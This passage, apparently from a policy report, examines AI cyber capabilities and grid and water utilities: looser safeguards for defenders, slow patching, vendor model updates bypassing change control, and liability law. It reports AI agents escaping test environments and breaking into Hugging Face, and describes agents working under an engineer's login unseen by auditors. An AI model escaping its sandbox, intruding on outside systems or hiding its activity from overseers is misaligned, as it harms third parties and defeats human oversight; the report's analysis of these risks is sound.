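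OpenAI plans to use its counterpart, Daybreak, to give more defenders access to Astra with looser cyber safeguards. It is unclear how many utilities take part.

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a central channel between infrastructure operators, the government and AI companies for patching flaws. According to S&P Global, it also told federal agencies to help local utilities get AI security tools.

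Finding software flaws faster helps plants less than offices. POWER notes that power companies often need an outage, the vendor's help and regulatory approval to install a patch, which can take months or years. Attackers can learn where the flaw is from a published fix, so a plant can be worse off until it installs the patch. Many industrial devices are also designed to carry out any correctly formed command, and patching coding errors doesn't change that.

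Critics object that AI developers are selling protection against a risk they create. The developers do have a conflict of interest. Anthropic and OpenAI build the models that make attacks cheaper, decide who may use those models for defence, and gain customers because people fear them. Security companies among Glasswing's partners also benefit from that fear. Nikesh Arora, who runs one of these companies, Palo Alto Networks, warned that within months such capability would be "available to anyone with a credit card and compute".

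He has a product to sell, but AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks supports his view. If other developers will soon release similar models, withholding early access from defenders would not remove the danger. The argument is a weaker defence of building the models at all, because the leading companies set the pace that the others follow.

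### Where responsibility is unclear

A vendor can change an AI feature after a utility has approved it. The CIP standards require companies to record the configuration of important systems and to control changes to it. But Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor's update to a model can alter how a tool behaves without changing the product's name or anything in that record, so the utility never files a change request. Ampyx Cyber suggests reopening the approval whenever a tool gains new permissions, data connections or a new model version, and requiring the vendor by contract to give notice of changes. Ampyx Cyber advises utilities on compliance, so it stands to gain from such work.

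Other measures cover part of this gap. National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order* (2026) describes an August 2026 order that lets the US energy department restrict foreign-made grid equipment, along with its software and remote access, but only where the department finds a link to a foreign entity of concern. The order therefore does not cover a domestic vendor's new AI feature. EPRI is developing a voluntary toolkit for judging whether AI is ready for grid operations, and T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* lists NERC among the initiative's founding members.

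An AI agent working under an engineer's login is harder to detect. Under FERC's staff report, the access rules cover AI tools in principle, but an auditor who sees only the engineer's approved name has no reason to ask about a second user. The AI Act may not help, because its high-risk category depends on a system's intended purpose, and an office assistant is not intended to protect equipment such as a water tank. However, if a utility gives a general-purpose model such a job, the Act treats the utility as the supplier, with all of a supplier's duties.

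The utility would probably answer to its regulator for what the agent did. Mondaq's analysis calls it an open question whether an AI's decision carries the same exposure as a person's, but notes that NERC's penalties also apply to unintentional violations. In November 2026, FERC's enforcement staff took the position that relying on AI is no defence against a charge of market manipulation, according to Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). That guidance is about energy trading and does not address plant controls.

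Whether the AI's developer would also have to pay depends on where the harm occurs and who suffers it. The EU's product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A resident whose home floods because of a defective AI system could claim compensation from the system's developer without proving negligence. The water company could not use the directive to recover the cost of its ruined pumps, because the directive excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes.

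In the United States, a utility that bought the AI would usually have to rely on its contract to recover its losses, and software contracts tend to cap the vendor's liability. A utility that an outside agent broke into, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, would have no contract with the developer and would have to show negligence, such as leaving a test environment open to the internet after earlier escapes. Customers who lost only income in the resulting blackout might recover nothing, since American courts often reject such claims without physical damage to the claimant. Prosecuting the developer would also be difficult, because the main federal computer-crime law generally requires that someone meant to gain access, and in these incidents the developer had not.
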